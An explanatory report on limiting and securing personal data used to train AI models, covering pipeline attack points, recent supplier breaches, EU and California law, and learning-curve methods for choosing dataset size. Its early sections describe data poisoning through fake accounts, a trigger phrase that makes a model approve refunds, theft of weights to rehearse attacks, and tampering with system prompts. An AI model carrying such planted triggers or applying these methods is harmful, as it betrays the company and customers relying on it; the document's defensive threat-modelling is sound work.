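# Data minimisation and security for AI training data, from collection limits to breach response

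## What can be breached: training data, model weights and running systems

Data minimisation means collecting, using and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose. Laws in the European Union, California and Brazil require it, in different words, of organisations that handle personal data, meaning any information that someone could link to an identifiable living person. It is also a security measure for organisations that train AI models. They hold large collections of data and, after training, model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model. An intruder may want to read or change the data or the weights. Holding less data helps far more against reading than against tampering.

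Training a model also puts sensitive data in the development environment, where engineers experiment and install outside software. Ordinary software developers can test their programs on made-up records and leave the real ones in the live system, but model developers mostly cannot, because a model has to learn from real examples. For this reason OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a chapter of an AI security guide from a non-profit software-security group, extends the live system's data protection to the development environment.

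### From a customer's message to a deployed model

A training pipeline is the people, storage, code, machines and suppliers that turn collected data into a deployed model. In *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) divide the parties into three roles. Clients supply the data, a collector gathers it, and a server trains the model and later runs it. In their example, the clients are patients and the collector is a hospital. The hospital pays a cloud provider to act as server because it lacks the resources to train a model itself. One organisation can also be both collector and server.

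This section uses an invented company, called the example company, to illustrate the stages. It sells goods online and has an archive of 1,000,000 past conversations between customers and its support staff. It wants a model that answers support questions, and it plans to fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Those examples could come from the archive. A typical conversation contains a name, an email address, an order number and a complaint, and a few contain information nobody asked for, such as a password that a customer pasted in. Under European law the company is the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, and it remains the controller when the files are on somebody else's machines.

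Collection begins when a customer types into the chat window. If the company rents its chat software, the supplier may hold the message before the company does. Engineers later export conversations from the archive and clean them by merging duplicates, dropping fields and removing names. They may also send a sample to a labelling contractor, whose staff mark which replies were good, so the contractor has a copy too. The cleaned set goes into storage, and the raw export stays beside it unless someone deletes it.

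The data often has to move again for training. Outside companies manage many of the clouds that host generative models, and OWASP notes that anyone who fine-tunes a model in such a cloud has to send the training data there. The machines save checkpoints, copies of the weights from partway through training or from its end, so one project can leave several usable models in storage. To deploy one of them, the company loads its weights onto a host's machines, adds a system prompt (standing instructions that shape every answer) and connects the model to its website.

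The live system logs new conversations. If the model works as an agent that can, for example, look up an order or issue a refund, the log is called an agent trace and includes what the agent read and did during the session. The developer may later use these logs for fine-tuning, which makes the live system a source of training data.

Outside suppliers can thus hold the data at nearly every stage. One of them, Fireworks AI, which runs and helps to train models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered a series of breaches in October 2026. According to *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), an advisory from Notion, the maker of a popular workspace program, Notion used Fireworks to serve open-weight models inside its product and to classify customers' AI chats for a feature that showed customers how they used AI. The breach exposed some of those chat transcripts. Customers' messages, and the models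 trained on them, can also end up with a supplier's own suppliers. As Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, moved from there to its development machines, and gained access to datasets and billing records. They also reached unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, according to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report on the company's updated bulletin.

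### Read access, write access and takeover

Read access lets someone see or copy something, and write access lets them change it. A credential (a password, key or token that opens a system) may carry either or both, and careful administrators grant write access much more sparingly.

Someone who reads the example company's training data learns which customers complained, what they complained about and where they live. An attacker who can add to or alter the data can change what the next model learns, which is known as data poisoning. OWASP lists tampering in storage, in transit and at the supplier. It also lists a method that needs no break-in, in which an attacker opens fake accounts and feeds the live system material that later becomes training data. Once the example company trains on its chat logs, anyone who can open a chat window can add small amounts of data to its training set.

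An intruder who can read a model's weights can copy them and run the model without the rate limits, access controls and detection that surround the original. OWASP describes two uses for such a copy beyond theft of intellectual property. The thief can try to extract training data from it, and can test attacks on it until one works, then use that attack against the live model. An intruder who can write to the weights can edit them or replace the model altogether, which is more direct than poisoning the training data.

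Attackers can target more than the weights of a running system. Read access exposes live conversations, logs and the system prompt. An attacker with write access can change the system prompt, the documents the system looks up before it answers, or the software that delivers answers to users. Any of these changes affects what customers get but leaves the weights unaltered, so a check on the weights alone would miss it.

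These last possibilities are what people usually mean by attackers "taking over" a model. The phrase has no settled technical definition, and OWASP classifies attacks in this area as leaks, theft and several kinds of poisoning. Here, model takeover means that an outsider gains the power to choose how a deployed model, or the system that delivers it, behaves. An intruder who only damages the training data, making the answers worse in ways nobody planned, has not taken over the model. The power may still be narrow. An attacker who can make the example company's model approve refunds whenever a message contains a certain phrase has taken over a small part of its behaviour, even if every other answer is normal.

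Theft falls outside the definition. If someone copies the example company's weights, the company loses secrecy, and that loss may be large, but its customers still get the same answers from the same model. 杨 classes the Fireworks breaches as "LLMjacking", which means stealing access tokens for AI models and reselling the use of them, although the name suggests a takeover. Some victims have run up abnormal bills of more than $100,000 in a day. The thief controls who uses the model and who pays, but the model itself behaves as before.

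Read-only access to one system can nonetheless lead to write access elsewhere. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes a breach in which an attacker copied agent traces from a read-only store, found credentials in them, and eventually placed a malicious extension where users of the company's code editor would download it.

### Six points of attack

Staab and colleagues mark six points in a pipeline where an adversary could access the data. In their labels, T stands for training and I for inference, which means running a trained model on new input.

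| Point of attack | Label in the survey | What the adversary gets at the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Raw training data | T-Collect | Conversations as customers typed them |
| Preprocessed training data | T-Preprocess | The cleaned set, before fine-tuning |
| Raw data submitted in use | I-Collect | A new customer's question on its way in |
| Preprocessed data submitted in use | I-Preprocess | The same question after filtering, just before it reaches the model's host |
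| Stored data | A-Store | Exports, cleaned sets and logs that the company has kept |
| The model | A-Model | The fine-tuned model, with whatever it retains of its examples |

The survey treats an eavesdropper on the network and a collector that clients have no reason to trust alike, because both pose the same privacy risk at the same point. The model differs from the other five points because exposure there is indirect: a file of weights does not contain a readable list of customers. But models memorise, meaning that they store particular training examples in a form that an attacker can sometimes recover. An attacker can also try membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data.

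Data flows forward, so a defence protects only the point where it is applied and the points after it. Anything a customer's own device removes before sending is missing from the raw export, the cleaned set, storage and the weights. If the example company drops email addresses during cleaning, anyone watching the collection point can still see them, and so can anyone who finds the raw export if the company kept it. A defence at the very end relies on everyone who handles the data earlier being trustworthy. The survey's example is central differential privacy, a method of training with calibrated noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. It protects people against an attacker who has the model, but not against one who opens the database.

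Staab and colleagues write that an early defence protects against later adversaries "in many cases", but there are exceptions. Cryptographic methods allow a company to train some simple models on data that stays encrypted throughout, so the collector never sees a readable record. Yet under ideal conditions the finished model is identical to one trained on the plain data, and it can leak just as much. An early defence protects against later leaks when it removes information, but not when it only hides the information from the collector, because the model still learns it. A cleaner training set also does not protect people who use the model afterwards, since a new customer can still type an address into the chat window.

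Suppose the example company copies only 100,000 of its million conversations into the pipeline. A thief who empties the training store gets at most those 100,000, and no attack on the pipeline can reach the other 900,000. They remain in the support archive, which needs its own protection. The people in the chosen 100,000 are no safer than before. The survey calls leaving out whole records horizontal minimisation and contrasts it with vertical minimisation, which keeps the record but removes or coarsens details in it. Vertical minimisation helps everyone whose record stays, though less than the number of deleted fields suggests, because an attacker can often infer a missing detail from the ones that remain.

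The Notion transcripts are a real case of the vertical kind. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the chats carried no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from, which made them much less useful to a thief seeking information about a particular firm. The missing labels did not protect the text itself, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

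Data that an organisation never collected cannot leak from it, but this protection does not extend to tampering. The survey's six adversaries all gain access to something, and none alters anything. Its definition of minimisation is similarly limited. It covers any change to the data that reduces the information an adversary can see, but an intruder who adds something to the data is not trying to see more.

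OWASP gives minimisation a small role in defending against poisoning. Removing input fields before training can make it harder for a model to memorise malicious examples that arrived from a supplier or through the live system. It has no effect on an attacker who can write to the data after the fields are removed. Some of the guide's other advice conflicts with minimisation, such as adding clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones and keeping the original data so that engineers can experiment with how much to distort it.

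So the example company could cut its training set from a million conversations to 100,000 and still be vulnerable to an intruder with write access to the store. An intruder who can replace the weights does not need the conversations at all. Minimisation affects the risk of takeover mainly indirectly, through what the stored data contains. For example, if the company deletes a password from its training set, nobody can steal it from there and use it to log in somewhere else.

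## Deciding what data may be collected

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, limits what personal data an organisation may put into a training set. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, which includes collecting, storing and sorting. Adequate data are sufficient for the purpose, so an organisation can break the rule by holding too little as well as too much. Relevant data have a real connection with the purpose. Data are necessary only if the organisation could not reasonably achieve the purpose without them.

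A lot therefore depends on how the organisation words its purpose. Article 5(1)(b) requires purposes to be specific and explicit, and it forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. The example company collected its conversations to answer customers. Training a model is a new use, so the company first has to show that it is compatible with the original purpose. The GDPR lists what to consider: the link between the two purposes, the relationship in which people handed over the data, how sensitive the data are, what the new use could do to those people, and what safeguards apply. The company has a good case if the model will answer the same kinds of question for the same shop, and a weaker one if it plans to sell the model to other shops.

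California's Consumer Privacy Act requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context of collection. Under the state's regulations, this depends on the minimum information needed for the purpose, the possible harm to consumers, and the safeguards the business has added. California's minimisation rule therefore includes weighing harm. Under European law, organisations do most of that weighing when they choose a legal basis, which they must have before processing starts. California has no general requirement to have a legal basis.

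### The EDPB's procedure

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities agree on how to read the GDPR, has drafted a procedure for web scraping, the automated copying of public web pages and a common source of training data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover private organisations that scrape for themselves or hire someone to do it. They also cover those that reuse a dataset somebody else has scraped, such as one from a data broker, according to the law firm Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026). The draft leaves out an organisation's own records, so the example company can follow the procedure only by analogy, though the GDPR still applies to its archive.

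The controller has to assess what it needs before scraping begins. The EDPB lists six measures for this stage:

- Consider synthetic data, meaning artificial records, in place of personal data.
- Define precise collection criteria, such as pages in one language or on one topic.
- Map the data, which means making an inventory of what kinds of data the sources hold.
- Filter out categories that the model does not need, such as bank transactions or locations, where it is possible to separate them.
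- Leave out whole sites that are full of such data, and sites that mainly minors use.
- Leave out sites that clearly object to scraping.

Collection criteria matter most for crawlers. Without them, a crawler follows every link it finds, and a short list of addresses can grow to cover a large part of the internet. By then the controller may have little idea whose data it holds.

The EDPB recommends using filters during collection that recognise personal data by their format. A regular expression (a pattern for matching text) can find most telephone numbers and social security numbers, but it would miss "my sister, who runs the bakery opposite the station", even though many people could identify her from that description. After collection, the controller should, where feasible, replace real records with synthetic ones, anonymise them (remove what identifies people) or pseudonymise them (replace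 identifying details with codes).

Site owners signal their objection with a CAPTCHA, a login check or a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. The EDPB does not treat a missing robots.txt file as consent. The scraping industry dislikes giving robots.txt legal weight. Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, by the chief legal officer of a company that sells scraping tools, calls it a rudimentary, 30-year-old standard and predicts "accidental monopolies" if it becomes a legal barrier. Zyte has an obvious interest, but its worry about monopolies has some merit. A large platform can block other companies' crawlers and still hold all its users' posts, and the draft does not address what the platform does with them.

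### The legitimate-interest test

Data that pass the minimisation test still need a legal basis under Article 6. Consent rarely works for scraping, because the scraper has no contact with the people concerned. In *Caught in the web*, the law firm Slaughter and May reads the draft as effectively ruling out consent. That leaves legitimate interest, which requires the controller to meet three conditions.

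The interest has to be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. In its December 2024 opinion on AI models (Opinion 28/2024), the EDPB gave three examples that could qualify: a conversational agent that assists users, a system for detecting fraud, and better threat detection in an information system. The example company's plan fits the first almost exactly. For a general-purpose model whose uses are not yet decided, the EDPB recommends describing the aim of development instead, for example whether it is commercial or scientific and whether the model is for internal or external use.

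The second condition, necessity, requires that the processing actually serve the interest and that there be no equally effective but less intrusive way of serving it. According to the EDPB, narrower collection criteria may decide whether the processing is necessary, and using pseudonymised or synthetic data may be the less intrusive way. This test overlaps heavily with the minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c), so a controller that has properly applied that principle has already done most of the work needed to show necessity.

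The controller then weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The case against collection is stronger when the data are more sensitive or the collection is indiscriminate and large-scale. It also depends on what people could reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, people who post on an open platform that warns its users about scraping can expect their data to end up in a training set, but people who post on a platform that blocks crawlers and bans the use of its users' data for AI would not expect this.

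A controller that fails the balancing test can add safeguards and repeat the test, but only safeguards beyond those the law already requires count. One such safeguard is an opt-out list that opens before collection starts. In one EDPB example, an organisation that gathers public voice recordings for a voice generator, and does nothing to protect them or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, a developer of a text generator can generally rely on it if the developer uses only freely accessible material that people plainly chose to publish, excludes copyrighted work, limits memorisation, names its sources, restricts problematic outputs and helps people to exercise their rights.

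Under Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting those data out of it, by attack or by ordinary queries, is insignificant. Otherwise the GDPR applies to the weights as well, and the company's choice of what to collect remains a legal problem even after it deletes the training set.

### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which include health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless one of a few exceptions applies. Financial details and passwords are not special categories, however damaging their loss would be. Any large body of text contains special-category data, and the controller often cannot tell until it has already collected them. A strict reading of Article 9 would make most large-scale training unlawful.

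The EDPB's solution to this draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. The Court held that the prohibition binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", since search engines do not choose what other people publish. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to scraping for AI under four conditions. The activity must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. The sensitive data must be incidental, meaning that some is collected despite real measures to exclude it. It must be difficult or impossible to assess how much sensitive data the material contains, and so to prevent its collection. The controller must also do what it can to stop the data from spreading.

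Meeting that last condition takes work at every stage. The controller filters before collection and deletes sensitive data as soon as it finds them, including when someone makes a plausible request. It tests whether attackers can extract such data from the model, filters the model's output, and monitors that output once the model is in use. The EDPB warns against treating any of this as a general exemption.

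The example company would have difficulty meeting the first condition, because its customers wrote to it directly, it can search its own archive, and it is not indexing other people's publications. If a customer returning compression stockings mentions a blood clot, the company holds health data and probably cannot rely on the search engines' defence. It can leave the conversation out of the training data or ask that customer for explicit consent.

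### A draft, and a law that may change

The EDPB took comments on its draft scraping guidelines from 8 July to 30 October 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) took a year to go from consultation draft to adoption, and at that pace the scraping guidelines would be ready in mid-2027. *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts small but important changes that leave the overall structure intact. The privacy group EPIC has asked the EDPB to go further.

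The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its proposed Article 88c would state explicitly that legitimate interest can justify using personal data to develop and run AI. The member states, negotiating as the Council of the EU, opposed the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In October they restored it as Article 88bis in their negotiating position, which the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced.

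According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council's text would keep both the balancing test and the right to object. It would also add a narrow exception for special-category data that get into a training set incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would help the example company more than the search-engine reasoning does. Cornelißen reports changes to the rules on legal basis, sensitive data and pseudonymised data, but none to the wording of Article 5(1)(c).

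Commentators disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. noyb, the privacy organisation of the campaigner Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make processing "in the context of AI" lawful automatically and let the profits of AI companies override people's rights. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the Commission's original version "clarifies, but it does not transform", and Cornelißen notes that many developers already rely on legitimate interest. The disagreement is over whether courts would still weigh the company's interests against people's rights in each case or would presume that the company wins.

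The existing rule still applies for now. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. The three institutions can negotiate only after that.

### Other regulators and decided cases

Most guidance from national and institutional regulators resembles the EDPB's, with differences on purpose and volume. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts in its guidance sheets on AI development (2024) that a general-purpose model can have a valid purpose. The developer has to name the type of system, such as a large language model, and its technically feasible capabilities, because stating that the project is commercial is not enough.

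The UK's Information Commissioner's Office was stricter about necessity in its response to its consultation on generative AI (2024). It initially held that most generative AI needed large-scale scraping. After hearing that publishers collect material directly and license it, it told developers to show why such alternatives would not work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote in its first guidance on generative AI (2024) that more training data do not necessarily give better results, and it prioritised dataset quality over size. EU institutions also work under a separate regulation that has no legitimate-interest basis, so the three-part test does not apply to them.

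The clearest rulings on excessive collection come from outside AI training. In *Schrems v Meta* (October 2024), the Court of Justice held that Article 5(1)(c) bars a social network from using all the personal data it has gathered for targeted advertising without limiting how long it uses the data or distinguishing between types of data. The Court did not specify a time limit or list which types could be used. In *Mousse* (January 2025), it held that a French railway company did not need to make online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", because a title was not indispensable for selling a ticket and the company could greet people neutrally. The Court's rulings cannot be appealed, and national courts must follow its interpretation of the law.

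In a smaller case, California's privacy agency fined the carmaker Honda $632,500 in March 2025, partly for demanding more personal information than it needed from people who wanted to opt out of the sale of their data. Honda settled, so no appeal followed.

Both European rulings concern purposes that are easy to describe. Selling a train ticket requires a short list of facts, and a court can consider whether each one is necessary. Nobody can draw up such a list for a model meant to write poems, fix code and explain tax law.

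### Does "necessary" limit a large training set?

Developers argue that such models need a lot of data, because models trained on more text answer better and a set that is too small or too carefully pruned leaves out dialects, minorities and rare problems. Testing for bias can also require the sensitive details that minimisation would remove, since a company cannot tell whether its model treats two ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which. The word "adequate" in Article 5(1)(c) gives this argument some legal support.

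Privacy advocates reply that no one can judge whether data is necessary without a definite purpose. If the purpose is to build a model that can discuss anything, all text is relevant, and a rule against unnecessary data excludes nothing. This objection is especially strong for companies that have held people's messages for decades. In noyb's criticism of the Council, Schrems objects that these companies could use all of that data for any project with "some 'AI' component".

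According to the EDPB, minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data, but it does prohibit processing personal data that the purpose does not need. This is coherent, and for some kinds of data it gives a limit that people can apply. For example, hardly any model gets better by learning a particular stranger's telephone number. A developer can filter out telephone numbers, and an auditor can search for any that remain, without either having to settle how much text a language model needs. The same limit applies to whole sources, so a developer who cannot explain what a forum for teenagers adds to its model should leave the forum out.

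The necessity test does little to limit the amount of ordinary text about people that a developer may collect, because it requires a less intrusive option only if that option is "equally effective". Suppose a developer could drop a billion forum posts and lose a tenth of a percentage point on a benchmark. The smaller set is less intrusive but, strictly speaking, not equally effective, so the test does not require it. A developer that values every small gain can justify nearly any volume this way. The balancing test could still prevent this, but it depends on whether the gain is worth the intrusion, and two regulators can reasonably disagree about that.

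Checking compliance is also hard. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, credits the EDPB with admitting that controllers may not know what they have collected, that models cannot easily unlearn, and that some of the necessary assessments belong partly to other authorities and courts, but argues that the requirements do not always take account of these admissions. The difficulty of unlearning is the most serious of these problems for minimisation. A regulator that finds unnecessary data in a stored dataset can order the company to delete them, but once a model has been trained on them, there may be no comparable remedy short of training it again.

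The rule limits the kinds of data that the developer of a general-purpose model may use far more than it limits the amount. When the purpose is narrow, the rule can also limit the amount, because the developer can define success and measure whether more data helps achieve it.

### The example company applies the rule

The example company first writes down its purpose, which is to train a model to answer questions about orders, deliveries and returns in its own web shop. A reviewer can then reject a field or a conversation that is unrelated to those subjects. A purpose as broad as "improving our services with AI" would give the reviewer no grounds to reject anything.

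The company then asks whether it needs real conversations. Its help pages contain the correct policies, and it could generate artificial dialogues from them. It suspects that these would miss the way customers describe a lost parcel, but that suspicion is weak evidence that real conversations are necessary. It plans to train one version without them and compare the results before making full use of the archive.

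Next it maps the archive field by field.

| Field | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's question and staff reply | Keep, after filtering | The model learns from these |
| Product category | Keep | Return rules differ by product |
| Date | Keep the month only | Shows which policy applied |
| Country of delivery | Keep | Shipping rules depend on it |
| Street address, telephone number, email address | Leave out | No answer depends on the actual value |
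| Customer's name and title | Leave out | The model can use a neutral greeting |
| Order number | Replace with a placeholder | The live system looks up the real one |
| Passwords and card details pasted into the chat | Leave out | Irrelevant, and dangerous if stolen |
| Name of the staff member | Leave out | Employees have data protection rights too |
| Satisfaction score | Use for selection, then drop | Helps to find good replies, but the model need not see it |

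Dropping the name and address columns does not remove those details from the text of messages. A customer may sign off with a full name or repeat an address in a complaint, so the company has to filter the messages as well.

The company then chooses conversations. Of the 1,000,000 in the archive, it excludes 400,000 as irrelevant because they predate the current returns policy and would teach the model wrong answers. It also excludes 150,000 that are spam, duplicates or chats with no staff reply, which leaves 450,000. It removes another 30,000 flagged by a filter for health and other special-category data. Finally, it removes 20,000 that involve legal disputes, customers under 18 or customers who have objected. At most, the remaining 400,000 may go forward, since the company has not yet shown that it needs them all.

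The calculation should include the filter's mistakes. Suppose 10,000 of the 450,000 conversations contained special-category data and the filter caught 95% of them. It removed 9,500 sensitive conversations and 20,500 harmless ones, leaving up to 500 sensitive ones in the set. The false alarms matter little because the company has more conversations than it needs. Keeping the remaining sensitive ones is harder to defend under current law. The company can lower the filter's threshold, check a random sample by hand and delete any sensitive conversations it finds, but it still cannot honestly record that none remain.

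For the balancing test, the example company considers what its customers would expect. They wrote to get a parcel back, and most would expect staff to read the message, but fewer would expect it to be used to train a model. The company has their email addresses, so it cannot claim that it is impossible to inform them. Similarly, the EDPB says a developer should inform people individually if it fine-tunes a model on posts from a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and addresses it holds. The example company emails its customers to explain the plan and gives them 30 days to object before training starts. The law does not require this waiting period, so it can count as an extra safeguard.

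The base model needs checking too, because another organisation chose its training data. The law firm Alston & Bird notes in *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* that, according to the EDPB, companies deploying a model can face enforcement if they fail to assess whether its developer processed personal data unlawfully. The example company asks the supplier where the data came from and what legal basis the supplier had for using it, and keeps the reply.

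The company keeps a written record of all this, because Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance. The record contains the purpose, the alternatives the company considered, the table of fields, the number of conversations removed at each step and why, the filter's measured error rate, the balancing test, the notice to customers and the supplier's answers. It also includes the name of the person who approved the decision and the date for reviewing it. Beside the 400,000 figure, the company leaves a blank for the number of conversations it will actually use, and fills it in after measuring how the model's answers improve with more conversations.

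## Measuring how much data a model needs

The example company may use up to 400,000 conversations, and its written record has a blank for the number it will use. It can choose that number by measuring how much the model improves as the training set grows.

Minimisation can cut whole records (horizontal) or the detail in each one (vertical), for example by dropping a field or replacing an exact age with a range. The company can test whether the model needs a field by training once with it and once without it and comparing the results. It is harder to decide how many records the model needs, because nearly every extra batch helps a little.

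### A stopping rule based on learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as its training set grows. The example company sets some conversations aside as a test set, and its support staff check the model's answers to the questions in them. The error is the share of answers that are wrong. Learning curves usually fall steeply and then flatten, and a common formula for this is

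error = a·n^(−b) + c

where n is the number of training examples. The constant c is the floor, the error that would remain however many examples of the same kind the company added. Some customers' questions are too vague to answer, for instance, and more conversations will not change that. The other term is the part of the error that more data can remove. Its size depends on a, and b determines how quickly it shrinks.

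The shape of the curve depends on the data as well as the model. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes a theoretical learner whose error falls exponentially when all kinds of example are equally common. When a few kinds are very common and most are rare, the same learner's error follows a power law, the slower decline in the formula above. Customers' questions are probably uneven in this way, since thousands of people ask where their parcel is and very few ask how to return half of a gift set.

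The company decides in advance how much improvement would justify using more data. It then trains models on small random samples, measures each on the same test set, and fits a, b and c to the results. The fitted curve predicts the error at the next larger sample size, so the company can estimate how much adding conversations would reduce the error before copying them out of the archive. Suppose the fit gives error = 0.05 + 2·n^(−0.5).

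| Conversations | Error | Gain from the fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 9% | |
| 10,000 | 7% | 2 points |
| 40,000 | 6% | 1 point |
| 160,000 | 5.5% | 0.5 points |

The company requires each fourfold increase in data to lower the error by at least one percentage point. The step from 10,000 to 40,000 just meets this requirement. The next step would lower the error by only half a point, so the company stops at 40,000, which is a tenth of the 400,000 it may use and 4% of the million in its archive. Using all 400,000 would lower the error only to 5.3%.

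The choice of one point as the threshold has no mathematical basis. With a threshold of half a point, the company would go on to 160,000 conversations. If customers ask 100,000 questions a month, the extra 120,000 conversations would prevent about 500 wrong answers in that time. The legal necessity test doesn't settle whether that is worth the added exposure, so someone has to decide. If a company writes down its threshold beforehand, a regulator at least has something definite to question.

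Medical researchers use a variant in which they choose the target performance in advance. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes how they fit a curve to pilot data and find the smallest sample that reaches the target. On the company's curve, a target of 6% takes 40,000 conversations, 5.5% takes 160,000, and no number is enough for 5%.

### Testing the rule on film and business ratings

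Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, used learning curves as a method for complying with the minimisation principle. Their system stops collecting data when the slope of the curve, the improvement from one more piece of data, falls below a threshold. They tested it on film ratings from MovieLens and business ratings from Google, with a model that predicts how a user would rate something new. The system started with 10% of the ratings and could add up to another 70% in small steps, refitting the curve after each one. They used the remaining 20% to check the results.

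They joined three power laws into one curve: one for the early phase, when the model has too little data to be useful, one for the phase of steady improvement, and one for the phase when improvement has almost stopped. A single power law tends to predict steady improvement for too long. On the larger Google dataset, at one threshold, a procedure with access to every measurement in advance stopped after collecting 42% of the available ratings, and the three-part curve stopped at 41%. A single power law with a floor, the example company's formula, stopped at 53%, and one without a floor stopped at 62%. The company should therefore expect its formula to err towards collecting too much.

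Shanmugam and colleagues also tried collecting selectively, starting with the ratings that the model predicted with the least certainty. This can reduce the total amount of data collected, but it took a large share of the data from a small number of users, and it worked less well when the starting data left out some users or items. They recommend collecting at random. They also point out that a company acting in bad faith could pick a type of model that needs a lot of personal data, then use that model's learning curve to justify collecting all of it.

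### Whether smaller datasets are more private

Those experiments measured accuracy and the amount of data, but not privacy. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) measured all three. They treated a dataset as a table and decided cell by cell what to keep. They aimed to keep as few cells as possible without the resulting model's performance falling more than a chosen amount below that of a model trained on the full table. Finding the exact answer is impractical, so they compared three approximate algorithms with simpler methods, such as dropping whole fields or removing records at random.

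Much of the data was unnecessary. On records of bank customers from a telemarketing campaign, the best algorithm kept 18.75% of the data with a two-point loss of accuracy, and 6.25% with a five-point loss. There was also no unique set of necessary data. Across five runs of one algorithm, each keeping a quarter of the cells, no two selections overlapped by more than about 26%.

The researchers then attacked the reduced datasets in two ways. In a re-identification attack, an attacker who knows some facts about a person ranks the records by how well they match those facts. The risk score is the average of 1 divided by the correct record's rank, so a score of 1 means the attacker always ranks the correct record first. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker fills in the missing cells using statistics from similar public data.

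Smaller datasets were generally more private, but often by much less than one would expect from their size. On a set of handwritten digits, re-identification risk stayed close to 1 for most algorithms even with about 20% of the data left. Dropping fields did little to reduce re-identification risk on any dataset, because the remaining fields could still single out a record. Removing records at random worked better, since nobody can re-identify a deleted record. Reconstruction risk remained significant even in the smallest datasets.

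The re-identification test was severe because the simulated attacker already had everyone's complete original record and only had to find its match. A real thief usually knows less, but the example company still should not treat dropping fields as anonymisation.

Ganesh and colleagues also scored each field by its number of distinct values and made the algorithm more likely to drop high-scoring fields, because a telephone number identifies someone far more easily than a gender does. On the digits, this cut re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. It also helped on the bank data, but not on a set of census records about employment.

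Staab and colleagues concluded in their 2025 survey that there is still no standard way to evaluate minimisation. Researchers disagree about how to measure usefulness, privacy and fairness, and those who study minimisation explicitly have worked almost entirely with tables and ratings, so there is little evidence on text. Staab and colleagues also warn of side effects. If a developer shrinks the dataset but keeps the same amount of training, the model trains on each example more often and is more likely to memorise it. For example, a model that would have trained once on each of 400,000 conversations would train ten times on each of 40,000. The example company can avoid this by shortening the training too, if the model remains accurate enough.

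### Measuring leakage alongside accuracy

Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Only What's Necessary*, extended this kind of measurement to surveillance video. They reduced the video in several ways, then trained one model to detect unusual events in it and another to guess private attributes, such as gender and skin tone. The videos used for detecting unusual events had no labels for private attributes, so they measured leakage on a separate set of 515 videos, reduced in the same way.

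| Reduction | Anomaly detection (50% is chance) | Leakage: average precision | Leakage: F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 70.2% | 0.396 |
| Every fifth frame | 77.1% | 69.0% | 0.329 |
| People blurred | 75.6% | 62.4% | 0.211 |
| Every fifth frame, people blurred | 73.9% | 61.4% | 0.201 |
| People masked out | 68.4% | 59.1% | 0.198 |
| Background removed | 50.6% | 68.2% | 0.259 |

The detection figures are for one of three anomaly datasets. Both leakage columns measure how well the second model guessed private attributes, so lower is better.

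Keeping only every fifth frame lowered detection by about six points but lowered leakage, measured by average precision, by only about one point, probably because a person's appearance is still visible in the remaining frames. Blurring lowered detection slightly more and leakage much more. Removing the background was the worst choice because it made detection almost useless and still leaked a lot.

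Aslam and colleagues chose every fifth frame with blurring as the best compromise. Blurring alone leaks only slightly more and gives slightly better detection, so the choice depends on the weight given to privacy. Of the two leakage measures, the F1 score fell by half, but average precision fell only from 70% to 61%. A company that reported only the F1 score would make its minimisation look much more effective.

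### Curves that mislead

Some learning curves fit the formula poorly. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained about two dozen types of model on many tables of data. In about 14% of cases, the error rose at some point as they added data, or the curve broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns. Power laws fitted these curves far worse than the others. The share of such curves ranged from 1.5% for decision trees to 58% for one type of support vector machine. It was 28% for a simple neural network, although rescaling the inputs fixed most of the network's problems. None of these models were large language models, so the percentages may not apply to the example company.

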